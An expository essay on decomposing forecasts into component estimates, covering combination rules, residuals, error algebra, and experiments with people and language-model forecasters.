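# Whether forecasts follow from their stated parts, in people and in language models

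## What it means for a forecast to follow from its parts

In forecasting, decomposition means breaking a question into smaller ones, estimating an answer to each, and combining the estimates to answer the original question. People use it for quantities, such as next year's sales of a product, and for probabilities, such as the chance that a government falls before June. Decision theorists, trainers of intelligence analysts, and popular writers on forecasting all recommend it. Their advice rests on two assumptions that can be false for both people and language models: that the final estimate comes from the smaller ones, and that deriving it this way makes it better.

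The usual slogan comes from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who wrote in 1968 that the spirit of decision analysis is to "divide and conquer" by splitting a complex problem into simpler ones, thinking those through, and joining the results with "a logical glue". The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) quotes him in a chapter for analysts and explains that splitting should help because working memory holds only about seven things at once. Most people cannot multiply 46 by 78 in their heads but can do it easily on paper, and a problem with eight variables has 28 possible relationships between pairs of them.

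The same chapter reprints a 1772 letter in which Benjamin Franklin describes listing reasons for and against a decision in two columns, striking out reasons of equal weight, and deciding by what remains. Franklin had parts but no glue in Raiffa's sense, because no rule fixes the answer once the list is complete. Nobody could therefore show that his decision failed to follow from his list, as they could if the parts were numbers and a rule connected them to the whole.

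### Four ways to combine the parts

The simplest rule multiplies and divides quantities. The physicist Enrico Fermi made it famous by asking students how many piano tuners there are in Chicago. Tetlock and Gardner, in *Upgrading Your Vision*, guess that the city has 2.5 million people and two pianos for every hundred of them, which makes 50,000 pianos. If each piano needs one tuning a year and a tuning takes two hours, the city supplies 100,000 hours of work. A tuner works perhaps 1,600 hours a year after travel, so there is work for 62.5 tuners. Tetlock and Gardner admit that several of these inputs are plain guesses. What they claim for the method is that it separates what the estimator knows from what he doesn't, and puts the guesses where others can inspect them. (A count of the Chicago yellow pages found 83 listings, some of them duplicates.)

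Each of the smaller estimates is a component. The 62.5 is a recomposed estimate, the result of combining the components using the rule that fits them. A direct estimate is the answer the person would have given to the whole question without computing it from components.

The probability that several things all happen in turn is a product of conditional probabilities: P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B), where the bar means "given". If a bill has a 0.6 chance of getting out of committee, and a 0.5 chance of passing the floor vote once it is out, it has a 0.3 chance of doing both. If 0.5 were instead the bill's overall chance of passing the floor, with the risk of dying in committee already included, the answer would be 0.5, and multiplying by 0.6 would count that risk twice. When only the unconditional probabilities of two events are known, only bounds can be calculated for the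 probability of both. It can be no higher than the smaller of the two numbers, and no lower than their sum minus one (or zero, if that is negative). For 0.6 and 0.5, that allows anything from 0.1 to 0.5. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) sets out both these bounds and the chain rule. People who disagree about whether to use long chains tend to agree that the probabilities in them must be conditional. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk defends a chain of his own against a critic but accepts the critic's demand for conditional numbers.

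When an outcome depends on which of several situations holds, the law of total probability weights the forecast for each situation by the chance of that situation. The situations must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. Let z be a rise in interest rates this quarter, with P(z) = 0.3, and let X be a profit warning from a housebuilder, with P(X|z) = 0.8 and P(X|not z) = 0.2. Then P(X) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The same weighting works for quantities. If the housebuilder expects to sell 100 homes after a rate rise and 200 otherwise, the forecast is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 200 = 170 homes. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) treats this weighting of quantities as a forecasting method in its own right.

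The last rule starts from a prior probability and adjusts it for evidence. It converts the probability p to odds, p/(1−p), and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. A prior of 0.4 gives odds of 0.667. Evidence with a ratio of 1.5 raises the odds to 1, and further evidence with a ratio of 0.8 lowers them to 0.8, which is a probability of 0.44. As in the chain, each ratio has to allow for the evidence already counted, so two newspaper stories written from one press release should lead to only one adjustment.

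Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns these multiplications into additions. The resulting scale, log-odds, is useful well beyond this rule because it stretches out the ends of the probability range. A move from 1% to 2% is about as large in log-odds as a move from 33% to 50%, which is reasonable because the first move doubles the chance of a rare event.

### A merger at 65%

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that two companies will complete a merger this year. She gives the shareholders a 0.8 chance of approving it, the regulator a 0.7 chance of clearing it if they do, and the financing a 0.9 chance of holding up if both say yes. The product of these probabilities is 0.504, but she announces a forecast of 0.65.

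The residual is the gap between the announced number and the recomposed one. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measures it in log-odds when comparing language models' direct answers with their own components. Here, 0.65 is 0.62 in log-odds and 0.504 is 0.02, so the residual is about 0.60. A residual of that size is about 15 percentage points near the middle of the range, but at the bottom it would be the difference between 1% and 1.8%.

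She may have forgotten the shareholders and multiplied only the other two steps, which gives 0.63. If so, she would presumably correct the mistake when a colleague pointed it out.

Or she may know something that the steps leave out. The product is the chance that all three steps go as described, but a merger can sometimes close by another route. For instance, the regulator may refuse the original deal, and the companies may then sell a division to satisfy it. For 0.65 to be right on these grounds, the merger would need about a 29% chance of closing even when at least one step fails. That may be quite reasonable. If it is, 0.504 is the worse forecast, and the remedy is to add the missing route as a component.

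She may also distrust the steps. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that a calculation gives only the probability of an event conditional on the argument behind it being sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the law of total probability again gives the overall probability, P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A). They imagine a report that puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe in that case, the risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

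Distrust of the breakdown is a legitimate reason for a residual, but it matters mostly when the parts imply a probability near 0 or 1. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw could raise 0.504 by at most 0.0005. To reach 0.65, the merger forecaster would have to think, for example, that her breakdown is as likely as not to be wrong, and that the merger has about a 0.8 chance if it is. She may think that, but it is much more doubt than a vague remark about models being imperfect would justify.

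The remaining possibility is that she first felt the merger was about two-thirds likely, then wrote down three sensible-looking steps that gave roughly that number. Something like this happens in language models. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) made a forecasting model answer without reasoning, and on 67% of test questions it gave the answer it most often reached after reasoning.

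All of this assumes that she meant her three numbers as conditional probabilities. If she meant them as separate, unconditional estimates, her forecast could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7 without contradicting them, and 0.65 is within that range. The residual alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

### Agreement, dependence and benefit

A decomposed forecast raises three separate questions. The first is agreement, or whether the final number matches the one its components imply. The second is dependence, or whether changing a component would cause the final number to change. The third is benefit, or whether the forecast is more accurate or better calibrated than it would have been without the decomposition.

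A good answer to one of these three questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others, though people often assume it does. A forecaster might feel that a merger has an even chance, write 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 for the steps because they multiply to about a half, and announce 0.5. Her forecast agrees with its components but doesn't depend on them, because she would still announce 0.5 if the regulator's figure changed from 0.7 to 0.4. A colleague might average the same three figures and announce 0.8. His forecast doesn't agree with its components, because the probabilities in a chain should be multiplied. But it depends entirely on them, and the same change to the regulator's figure would lower it to 0.7.

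Writing out the steps can improve a forecast that neither agrees with its components nor depends on them. It might lead a forecaster to read the regulator's past decisions, and the reading might improve her final number even if she never calculates it from the steps. The Center for the Study of Intelligence similarly argues for putting problems on paper, where they keep prompting further thoughts. A forecast can also agree with its components and depend on them completely without being more accurate. A recomposed estimate always agrees with its components and depends on them, because it is calculated from them. Yet when MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed two earlier studies, decomposition improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain values and failed to improve it on six others.

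A decomposition is decorative if its stated components could change or disappear without changing the final forecast. The definition concerns only whether the forecast depends on the components, so a decorative decomposition may have flawless arithmetic and may even have helped its author. It misleads readers who think the components are the reasons for the forecast and dispute them in the hope of changing it.

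The term "decorative" comes from *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which applies it to steps in a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. A step is decorative if it has very little causal effect on that answer. The test is to slightly alter the numbers in the step and prompt the model for its answer again, once with the earlier steps intact and once with them altered too. The second run matters because a step can seem to have no effect when nearby steps carry the same information. If the merger forecaster has written "so about 0.5" further down the page, changing the 0.7 may not change the answer, even though the 0.5 came from the 0.7.

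### Scores, and the studies that can use them

Judging benefit requires known outcomes and a way to score forecasts against them. For quantities, a common score is the error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. If the true value is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 both score 5, and a perfect estimate scores 1.

The standard measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better. If the merger goes through, 0.65 scores 0.12 and 0.504 scores 0.25; if it collapses, they score 0.42 and 0.25. It therefore takes a long run of questions, not one merger, to tell which forecast was better. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the meteorologist Glenn Brier added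 up the squared errors on "rain" and "no rain", so his version runs from 0 to 2, while the usual modern form for yes-or-no questions runs from 0 to 1.

Calibration is narrower. A forecaster is calibrated if events she puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Researchers often summarise miscalibration as expected calibration error. They sort forecasts into bands by stated probability, take the gap in each band between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bands. Good calibration does not require much knowledge. Brier's ten sample forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have been perfectly calibrated but scored worse, at 0.42.

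Coherence differs from both because it concerns only whether a set of probabilities obeys the rules of probability. A forecaster who gave the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning the 2024 US presidential election was incoherent whoever won, while one who gave them 90% and 10% was coherent but might have been badly wrong. Agreement between a forecast and its components is a form of coherence, so anyone can check it before the outcome is known. Paleka and colleagues released a set of such checks on questions that resolve in 2028.

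If the forecaster can see the components when she gives the final number, a match may show only that she can multiply, or that she picked components to fit. Potash therefore tests whether the underlying judgments agree by asking a language model the whole question and each component in separate calls, so that the model can't see its other answers.

To test whether a forecast depends on a component, a researcher has to change or remove that component and see whether the forecast changes. This is fairly easy with a language model, which can be run again from the edited text, but harder with a person, who remembers the first answer. A similar test changes the evidence instead of the stated steps. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from a model's prompt and compared the new forecast with the old.

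The best design for measuring benefit is a randomised comparison on questions with known answers. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly assigned 151 students to answer either whole questions or the same questions broken into parts. The second group estimated only the parts, which the researchers had chosen so that simple arithmetic would give the answer. This guaranteed agreement and dependence, so the experiment could test whether recomposed estimates beat direct ones, but not whether students would have followed their own parts if they had produced the final number themselves. Records of working forecasters show what people do with their components when nobody does the arithmetic for them. However, forecasters who write components down may also read more and update more often, which could explain a better score.

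## What probability theory predicts about recombined estimates

A recomposed estimate is more accurate than a direct one when the combined error from its components is smaller than the error in the direct estimate. How the component errors combine depends on the rule that joins the components, so simple algebra shows where decomposition should help and where it should hurt. The algebra requires knowing how large a forecaster's errors are and how strongly those errors are correlated. Few forecasters know either for their own judgments, so the algebra is more useful for spotting doubtful decompositions than for computing anyone's accuracy.

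### Multiplying quantities

If two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. MacGregor and Armstrong use this example to warn that errors in the same direction can be "explosive". If one component is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low. Anyone who multiplies estimates is therefore relying partly on some of the errors to offset each other.

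The logarithm of a product is the sum of its components' logarithms, so the components' log errors add. Suppose there are n components, each log error has a standard deviation of s, and any two log errors have a correlation of r. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. There are n variances of s² and n(n−1)/2 pairs, each with a covariance of r·s², so the variance of the product's log error is n·s²·(1+(n−1)r).

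With four components and s = 0.3, each component is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.35 (one standard deviation on the log scale). If the errors are independent, the log of the product has a variance of 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so the product is typically wrong by a factor of 1.8. If the errors are correlated with r = 0.5, the variance rises to 0.9 and the typical error to a factor of 2.6. If the same person would typically be wrong by a factor of 2 when answering the whole question directly, she should decompose it when her errors are independent and answer it directly when r is 0.5, even though she knows each component equally well in both cases.

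A recomposed estimate with four components is more accurate than the direct estimate only if each component's log standard deviation, s, is less than half that of the direct estimate when the errors are independent, and less than a third when their correlation, r, is 0.5. These thresholds sharpen MacGregor and Armstrong's conditions, which are that the target is hard to estimate, the parts have smaller relative errors than the whole, and the errors have no strong positive correlation. Parts that are only slightly easier to estimate than the whole would meet the second condition, but multiplying four of them would usually produce a larger error than estimating directly. Splitting a component further helps only if the new pieces are easier by enough to offset the error added by having more of them.

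Errors in the components go together mostly because one person makes all of them. Someone who tends to underestimate large numbers will underestimate every large number in the calculation. However, a shared error cancels out when the calculation divides one affected component by the other. In the piano tuner calculation, overstating both the length of a tuning and a tuner's working year by 20% leaves the estimated number of tuners unchanged.

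### Weighting by situation

The law of total probability involves averaging, so it treats errors more kindly. Let p be the probability of a situation, a the probability of the event in that situation, and b its probability otherwise, so that the recomposed estimate is p·a + (1−p)·b. A small error in a changes the result by p times as much, and a small error in b by 1−p times as much. An error in p changes it by a−b times as much, because it shifts weight from one conditional probability to the other. If the three errors are independent, the variance of the result is approximately

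p²·var(a) + (1−p)²·var(b) + (a−b)²·var(p).

The housebuilder in the previous section faced a 0.3 chance of a rate rise, and a profit warning was much more likely after a rise. The table keeps the chance of a rise at 0.3 and varies the gap between the probability of a warning with a rise and the probability without one. It assumes that every judgment, including a direct estimate of the chance of a warning, has an error with a standard deviation of 0.10.

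| Chance of a warning after a rate rise | Chance of a warning otherwise | Recomposed estimate | Standard deviation of its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.077 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.097 |
| 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.110 |

When the conditionals are close together, an error in the forecaster's estimate of the chance of a rate rise hardly affects the forecast. She has in effect answered nearly the same question twice and averaged the answers, which reduces the noise. When the conditionals are far apart, most of that error passes into the forecast. If all the estimates have equal errors, the two methods are equally accurate when (a−b)² equals 2p(1−p). For p = 0.3, that is a gap of about 0.65 between the conditionals.

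The bottom row is probably too pessimistic. When conditionals are that far apart, the condition often nearly determines the outcome, and the forecaster may then know both conditionals quite precisely. If their errors had a standard deviation of only 0.04, the recombined estimate's error would have a standard deviation of 0.086, and decomposing would make her forecast more accurate. The gain would come from replacing a question about a housebuilder with one about interest rates, which she would still need to be able to answer.

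The top row probably understates the error, because someone who is too pessimistic about the company will be too pessimistic in both situations. If the errors in the two conditionals have a correlation of 0.5, the top figure rises to 0.089 and the middle one to 0.107, which is worse than the direct estimate. If the correlation is perfect, averaging removes no noise.

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, used a measurement model from psychometrics, the theory of mental testing, to derive the random error of a decomposed estimate from the properties of its components. They expressed the effect of decomposing as a percentage change in error. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), which reports experiments with business students, attributes the advantage of decomposing partly to a reduction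 in random error and partly to fewer overly extreme answers.

Averaging over 25 equally likely situations would cut the standard deviation to a fifth if the conditionals were nearly equal and their errors independent, but nobody can form 25 independent opinions about a housebuilder. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* criticises earlier analyses for assuming that the precision of the components stays constant as the number of situations grows, which it considers unreasonable and, for some components, mathematically impossible. If precision can change with the number of situations, decomposition is never worthwhile in some cases, always worthwhile in others, and in others helpful only near the best number of situations.

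### Chains of steps

A chain of conditional probabilities is a product, so random errors in the steps partly cancel, as they do in estimates of quantities. Errors in the same direction are a worse problem because they compound. If six steps each have a 0.9 chance, given the steps before, the chance of all six is 0.53. A forecaster who understates each step by a tenth, at 0.81, gets 0.28, which is almost half below the correct figure. Independent random errors of about a tenth would typically put the product off by only a quarter, in either direction. The error in the product grows with the square root of the number of steps when the errors are random, and with the number of steps when they share a bias.

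Such a bias can look like ordinary caution at each step. Someone who dislikes going above 0.9 may write 0.9 for six steps that each deserve 0.99, which lowers the product from 0.94 to 0.53. If they had answered the whole question directly, the same habit would have affected their estimate only once.

Failing to condition later steps on earlier ones often has a similar effect. If a merger needs clearance in the United States, the European Union and Britain, and each regulator, considered alone, has a 0.7 chance of granting it, multiplying those figures gives 0.34. But the regulators are assessing much the same market, so a clearance from one makes clearance from the others more likely. If the second has a 0.9 chance of agreeing once the first has cleared the deal, and the third a 0.95 chance once both have, the correct product is 0.60. When one success makes the next less likely, multiplying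 the standalone figures gives too high an estimate. For instance, lenders may refuse to finance a price high enough to win over the shareholders.

Leaving out a second route to the event also makes a chain's product too low. In the earlier merger example, the chance that the shareholders would approve and the regulator would then refuse was 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If the companies could rescue the deal in half of those cases by selling a division, the forecast would rise by 0.12, from 0.50 to 0.62. Describing the first route in more detail would make the error larger, because each extra detail lowers the product without making the merger any less likely. The product is too high when the listed steps are all necessary but not sufficient, for example if a court also has to dismiss a lawsuit that nobody listed.

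When a chain's product falls below someone's direct estimate, the direct estimate may be the faulty one. Two things together cannot be more probable than either alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) argue in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that intuitive judgment does not follow this rule, because a combination can seem more representative, or typical, than one of its parts. If a merger can't close without the regulator's approval, and the regulator has a 0.7 chance of clearing it, then a direct estimate of 0.75 that the merger will close is inconsistent with that 0.7, whatever the other probabilities in the chain are.

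### Odds and overlapping evidence

The main danger in forecasts that start from a prior and adjust it is counting the same evidence more than once. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes such a procedure for language models. The model derives a base probability, lists further factors that bear on the event, and assigns each an odds multiplier. A fixed formula then multiplies them all together. The formula is valid only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that for somebody who already knew the outcome, learning one piece would not change the probability of the others.

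Suppose an analyst publishes a favourable note on 60% of mergers that go through and 20% of those that don't, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. Favourable notes from two such analysts working independently would multiply the odds by 9 and raise a prior of 0.4 to 0.86. Now suppose the second analyst copies the first analyst's note half the time and works independently otherwise. After a favourable first note, the chance of a favourable second one is 0.8 if the merger is going through (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) and 0.6 if it isn't (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). The second note therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.33. Together, the two notes multiply the odds by 4, so the correct forecast is 0.73.

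The error is larger when the evidence is completely duplicated. Three reports of a single fact, each given a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the same prior to 0.95, when the fact justifies only 0.67. In log-odds, counting the evidence three times triples the adjustment.

Cao and colleagues include two checks against double counting, both carried out by the language model. In the scope check, the model looks for factors that are already part of the base probability. For example, a base taken from today's share price may already reflect yesterday's earnings news. In the independence check, the model looks for factors that work through the same cause, which it must then revise, merge or discard. Discarding a factor that overlaps only partly with another loses information, as when a forecaster ignores the second analyst and stops at 0.67. Both checks depend on how well the model judges what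 overlaps.

### What a residual proves

Potash points out that a residual cannot be larger than the sum of the errors in the direct and recomposed estimates. If d is the direct estimate, c the recomposed one and t the right answer, all in log-odds, then the residual is d − c = (d − t) − (c − t), so |d − c| ≤ |d − t| + |c − t|.

The merger forecast was 0.65, but its components implied 0.504, a residual of about 0.60 in log-odds. At least one of the two numbers must be wrong by 0.30 or more in log-odds. Both are wrong by about that much if the right answer is 0.58, one is exactly right if it is 0.65 or 0.504, and both are far too low if it is 0.9.

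This assumes that each estimate has a correct value. Potash could calculate the exact probabilities in his puzzles, but nobody can do that for a merger, which either happens or doesn't. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, suggest two ways to interpret error in such cases. One assumes that the forecaster has coherent underlying probabilities and that her stated ones measure them imperfectly, as a test score measures ability. The other introduces an outside investigator who has coherent probabilities of her own and updates them using the forecaster's statements as evidence. Under the first approach, a residual shows that the forecaster has misreported at least one of her own beliefs, but not that she is wrong about the world.

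The residual does not identify the faulty number in either case. Lindley and colleagues imagine a meteorologist who gives a 0.4 chance of rain tomorrow, a 0.8 chance of rain the day after if tomorrow is wet, and a 0.2 chance of rain on both days. The first two figures imply 0.32 for both days. He could make his forecasts coherent by raising the 0.2 to 0.32, cutting the 0.8 to 0.5, or cutting the 0.4 to 0.25. Brown and Lindley (1978) observe in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)* that arbitrary adjustment can make any set of judgments coherent, so coherence alone gives no reason to prefer one adjustment to another.

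Their most telling case is an American defense official who had to estimate how many Soviet soldiers were under arms in Eastern Europe in November 1977. He could take the figure from a thorough study of March 1976 and multiply it by the growth since then. Or he could take a reliable estimate for one sector of Poland and divide it by that sector's share of the total. He tried several such formulas, and the recomposed estimates were quite different, so a rule of trusting the decomposition would not have settled which one to use.

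Brown and Lindley note that decision analysts commonly give precedence to the more complex formulation. One alternative they explore is to judge how far each estimate might shift on further reflection, and to adjust the least stable ones most. That seems sensible, although people can be inconsistent about stability too. For language models at least, always favoring the same kind of estimate would be a mistake, because Potash found that when the direct and recomposed estimates clashed, the direct one tended to be worse in some models and the recomposed one in others.

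A zero residual proves less than a large one, because the residual is the direct error minus the recomposed error, and equal errors cancel however large they are. For example, a forecaster who thinks a regulator is more favorable to a merger than it is will probably overestimate both the chance of regulatory approval and the chance that the merger goes through. Her direct and recomposed forecasts may then agree closely even though both are too high.

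The recombined estimate may also agree with the forecast because the forecaster chose the parts to make it agree. With three steps and a target, she can pick two of the probabilities freely and solve for the third, as long as the answer doesn't exceed 1. The odds rule is even easier to fit, because some likelihood ratio will turn any prior strictly between 0 and 1 into any target in the same range. Getting from 0.4 to 0.65 takes a ratio of about 2.8, and a forecaster can usually find some evidence that seems to justify it.

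The adjustments can be small because they compound, just as small biases do. To bring the merger components into line with 0.65, she could change 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.87, 0.76 and 0.98. A colleague who would question a jump from 0.50 to 0.65 might not object to any of these changes. They may also be justified, since a forecaster who trusts her overall impression may have good reason to revise the parts. But after such a revision, the components no longer provide independent support for the total.

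A forecaster can also get a residual of zero by never making a direct estimate. Brown and Lindley describe collecting only as many judgments as the calculation needs as a "naive" way of avoiding incoherence. The forecaster may still hold inconsistent beliefs that a direct estimate would reveal.

### Averaging the two estimates

If a direct estimate and a recomposed one have different errors, combining them can be more accurate than using either alone. In the earlier example with four components, the product was typically wrong by a factor of 1.8 when the errors in its components were independent, and the direct estimate by a factor of 2. If the errors of these two estimates are also independent of each other, averaging them on the log scale cuts the typical error to a factor of 1.6. Averaging can make a decomposition useful even when it is less accurate than the direct estimate. The product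 with correlated components was typically wrong by a factor of 2.6, but averaging it with the direct estimate still reduces the typical error to a factor of 1.8.

An equal average of two estimates with independent errors is more accurate on average than the better estimate if the worse one's variance is less than three times the better one's. Beyond that, the better estimate should get more weight, with weights inversely proportional to the variances. The gain from averaging shrinks as the errors become more correlated. With the error factors of 1.8 and 2, it disappears at a correlation of about 0.7.

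Lindley and colleagues compare the forecaster to a surveyor, who locates a point more precisely by taking bearings from several places, even though the bearings never quite agree. Their example is the chance of a major American energy crisis in the next decade. A forecaster could judge it directly, compute it by considering whether there will be an oil embargo, and compute it again by considering whether someone will develop effective new methods of using solar energy. Reconciling the three answers adds precision if each contains valid information that the others lack. They admit that the analogy is imperfect, because a surveyor can repeat his measurements, whereas a forecaster is likely to remember her first answer.

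People seem to average their estimates without being told to. MacGregor and Armstrong mention an experiment by MacGregor and Lichtenstein in which people estimated a quantity by two methods and then reconsidered it. Their revised answers generally fell between the two estimates. A final number that differs from the product of the stated parts may therefore be a reasonable compromise between that product and a direct estimate the forecaster never wrote down.

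For the merger, 0.65 is about halfway between the product of 0.504 and a direct estimate of 0.80. If the forecast is an average of the two, it still depends on its components, but it changes only half as much as the product does. Cutting the regulator's chance from 0.7 to 0.4 would lower the product to 0.29 and the forecast only to 0.54. Anyone disputing the forecast therefore needs to see the 0.80 as well as the steps. Averaging can't explain a final number that is above both estimates or below both.

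Averaging is also a poor way to correct an error that the forecaster can identify. If the product is too low because it omits a route to the outcome, averaging it equally with an unbiased direct estimate removes only half of the bias. In the merger example, including the possible sale of a division raises the recomposed estimate to 0.62, which closes most of the gap without averaging.

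## Experiments on estimating quantities in parts

Most experiments on decomposition ask people to estimate quantities that they don't know but that researchers can look up, such as how much tobacco American farmers grew in 1969. Researchers can therefore score the answers immediately. But these quantities are in the present or the past, so the results apply to forecasting only to the extent that estimating them is like predicting future ones.

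In some experiments the participants combine their estimates of the parts into a final answer, and in others the researcher does. When the researcher combines them, the study can measure whether estimating in parts helps, but not whether the participants' own final answers follow from their parts.

### Tobacco, film and sugarless gum

Armstrong and colleagues randomly assigned 151 business students to estimate up to five quantities, either as whole questions or in parts. From easiest to hardest, the quantities were the number of American families in 1970 (57 million), high school dropouts in 1969 (2.7 million), packs of Polaroid color film used in 1970 (51 million), pounds of tobacco produced in 1969 (1.8 billion), and handwritten postcards that Philadelphia high schools sent to a radio station to win a free concert (66.5 million).

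Two of the researchers and another professor wrote the breakdowns before any of them knew the answers. They looked for parts that people would know something about and that affected the result about equally. Many of the parts were percentages, so even an uninformed guess could not exceed 100.

The tobacco question had 14 parts. Students estimated the US population, then the percentages of people who smoked cigarettes, smoked pipes, smoked cigars and chewed tobacco. For each habit, they estimated how many units (cigarettes, pouches, cigars or bags) a user consumed per day and how many of those units there are in a pound of tobacco. Lastly, they estimated what percentage of the tobacco was exported.

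Suppose a student thought that 30% of 200 million people smoked 20 cigarettes a day, and that a pound of tobacco made 400 cigarettes. Cigarettes would then use about 1.1 billion pounds of tobacco a year. If the other three habits added a tenth to this, and growers exported 30% of what they produced, total production would be 1.7 billion pounds. This is close to the right answer, and the student would reach it without having to picture a billion pounds of tobacco.

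The form had no space for a total, so the researchers calculated it. The students who received whole questions were free to break them up, but few wrote down any calculations. The table gives the median error ratio for direct estimates, then for recomposed estimates, in each of the three groups of students.

| Quantity | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | not asked | 1.3, 1.3 | 1.4, 1.2 |
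| Dropouts | 5.3, 2.2 | 5.4, 2.3 | 5.9, 6.0 |
| Polaroid film | 21.1, 2.1 | 10.2, 7.0 | 5.1, 2.7 |
| Tobacco | 103.2, 2.1 | 18.0, 7.4 | 9.0, 5.7 |
| Postcards | not asked | 831.3, 147.8 | 351.0, 184.7 |

Decomposition did significantly better than direct estimation in nine of the 13 comparisons and slightly worse in only one. It also prevented many of the largest errors. For tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the estimates recomposed from parts.

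Decomposition generally improved estimates more on the harder questions, and Armstrong and colleagues concluded that it helps most where people know least. But even a greatly improved estimate could still be very inaccurate. The recomposed postcard figures were typically wrong by a factor of well over 100, presumably because students still had to guess how many cards a teenager would write for a free concert and had no idea of the answer.

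### The effect of thinking longer

A commenter on *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, an essay reviewing the research, argues that people who have to break up a question will on average think about it more. This casts doubt on any positive finding, because the extra thought could explain it instead of the decomposition.

The third group of students partly tests whether estimating in parts helps because it makes people think longer. Armstrong and colleagues had told the first two groups that the task would take less than 15 minutes, but they told the third to use the full 15 minutes. This gave students with whole questions about three minutes for each answer, while those with the parts had 30 blanks to fill in. The third group's direct estimates for film, tobacco and postcards were better than those of the earlier groups, as expected if longer thought helps, but the researchers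 had also reworded and reordered the questions, so time may not be the reason. Recomposed estimates still had the smaller median error on four of the five questions. On tobacco, however, their advantage was much smaller, with an error of 5.7 against 9.0 for direct estimates, compared with 2.1 against 103.2 in the first group. Extra thought may explain part of the gain in the other groups, but probably not all of it. Cash prizes for the second group, which might have been expected to increase effort, had no evident effect on accuracy.

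MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), in *Structuring knowledge retrieval*, came closer to separating effort from structure. They asked 16 questions, such as how many people American hospitals employ, and gave five groups different amounts of help:

- One group received no help.
- Another listed the factors they thought relevant and then answered the question.
- A third group also made a list, but estimated every item on it before answering.
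- A fourth received the researchers' own parts, estimated them, and then answered without being told how to combine them.
- The last group received the same parts with instructions for combining them, and followed the instructions to reach an answer.

Accuracy and agreement between participants generally improved as the help became more structured. People who devised their own list of parts and estimated every item generally did less well than people who received the researchers' parts, which suggests that effort alone doesn't explain the improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the more structured forms may also have taken longer to complete.

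Lichtenstein and MacGregor (1984), in *Structuring as an Aid to Performance in Base-Rate Problems*, had earlier tested lists on a different kind of problem. They asked college students for probabilities that depend partly on how common something is to begin with, which people tend to ignore. Here too, students who listed relevant factors did no better than students without help. Those given an algorithm, a set of steps for calculating the answer, did distinctly better on the first problem but not on the second.

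The 1988 experiment is unusual because the participants combined the parts themselves, and only some of them had a rule for doing so. Those without the rule were in much the same position as a forecaster who writes down several parts and then announces a number, which need not be the number the parts imply. Their weaker results may mean that they combined the parts badly, or that they estimated the parts and then largely ignored them. Even with a rule, people can give an answer that doesn't match their parts, because they make mistakes in following it. Lichtenstein and MacGregor found a high rate of arithmetic errors among their students.

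### Extreme quantities and ordinary ones

MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that decomposition helps mainly when the answer is both extreme and uncertain. People find very large numbers hard to judge, and may write down a smaller number that seems more reasonable. For example, the 1975 paper originally gave the number of postcards in the radio contest as 66.5 billion, a thousand times too high, and later papers repeated the figure without questioning it.

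To test their suspicion, they picked two sets from the 16 questions used in 1988. Six extreme questions, including the ones about gasoline, cigarettes and mail, had answers of more than seven digits, and people disagreed widely on them. Five ordinary questions, such as the numbers of physicians and marriages, had smaller answers on which people roughly agreed. On the extreme questions, the median error ratio was 99.3 for direct estimates and 3.0 for recomposed ones. On the ordinary questions, it was 1.8 for direct estimates and 2.3 for recomposed ones, so decomposition made the answers slightly worse.

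These ratios measure the error in each group's average answer, using totals calculated from the components. Because individual errors partly cancel in an average, one person working alone would usually be wrong by a factor of more than 3.0, and an average that is wrong by a factor of 99.3 shows that people were mostly wrong in the same direction. Decomposition seems to have removed a shared bias that asking more people would not have removed.

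The 1975 data fit the pattern less well. Decomposition cut the median error ratio on the three hardest questions from 18.0 to 5.7, but it also improved estimates of the number of dropouts, which was neither extreme nor especially uncertain.

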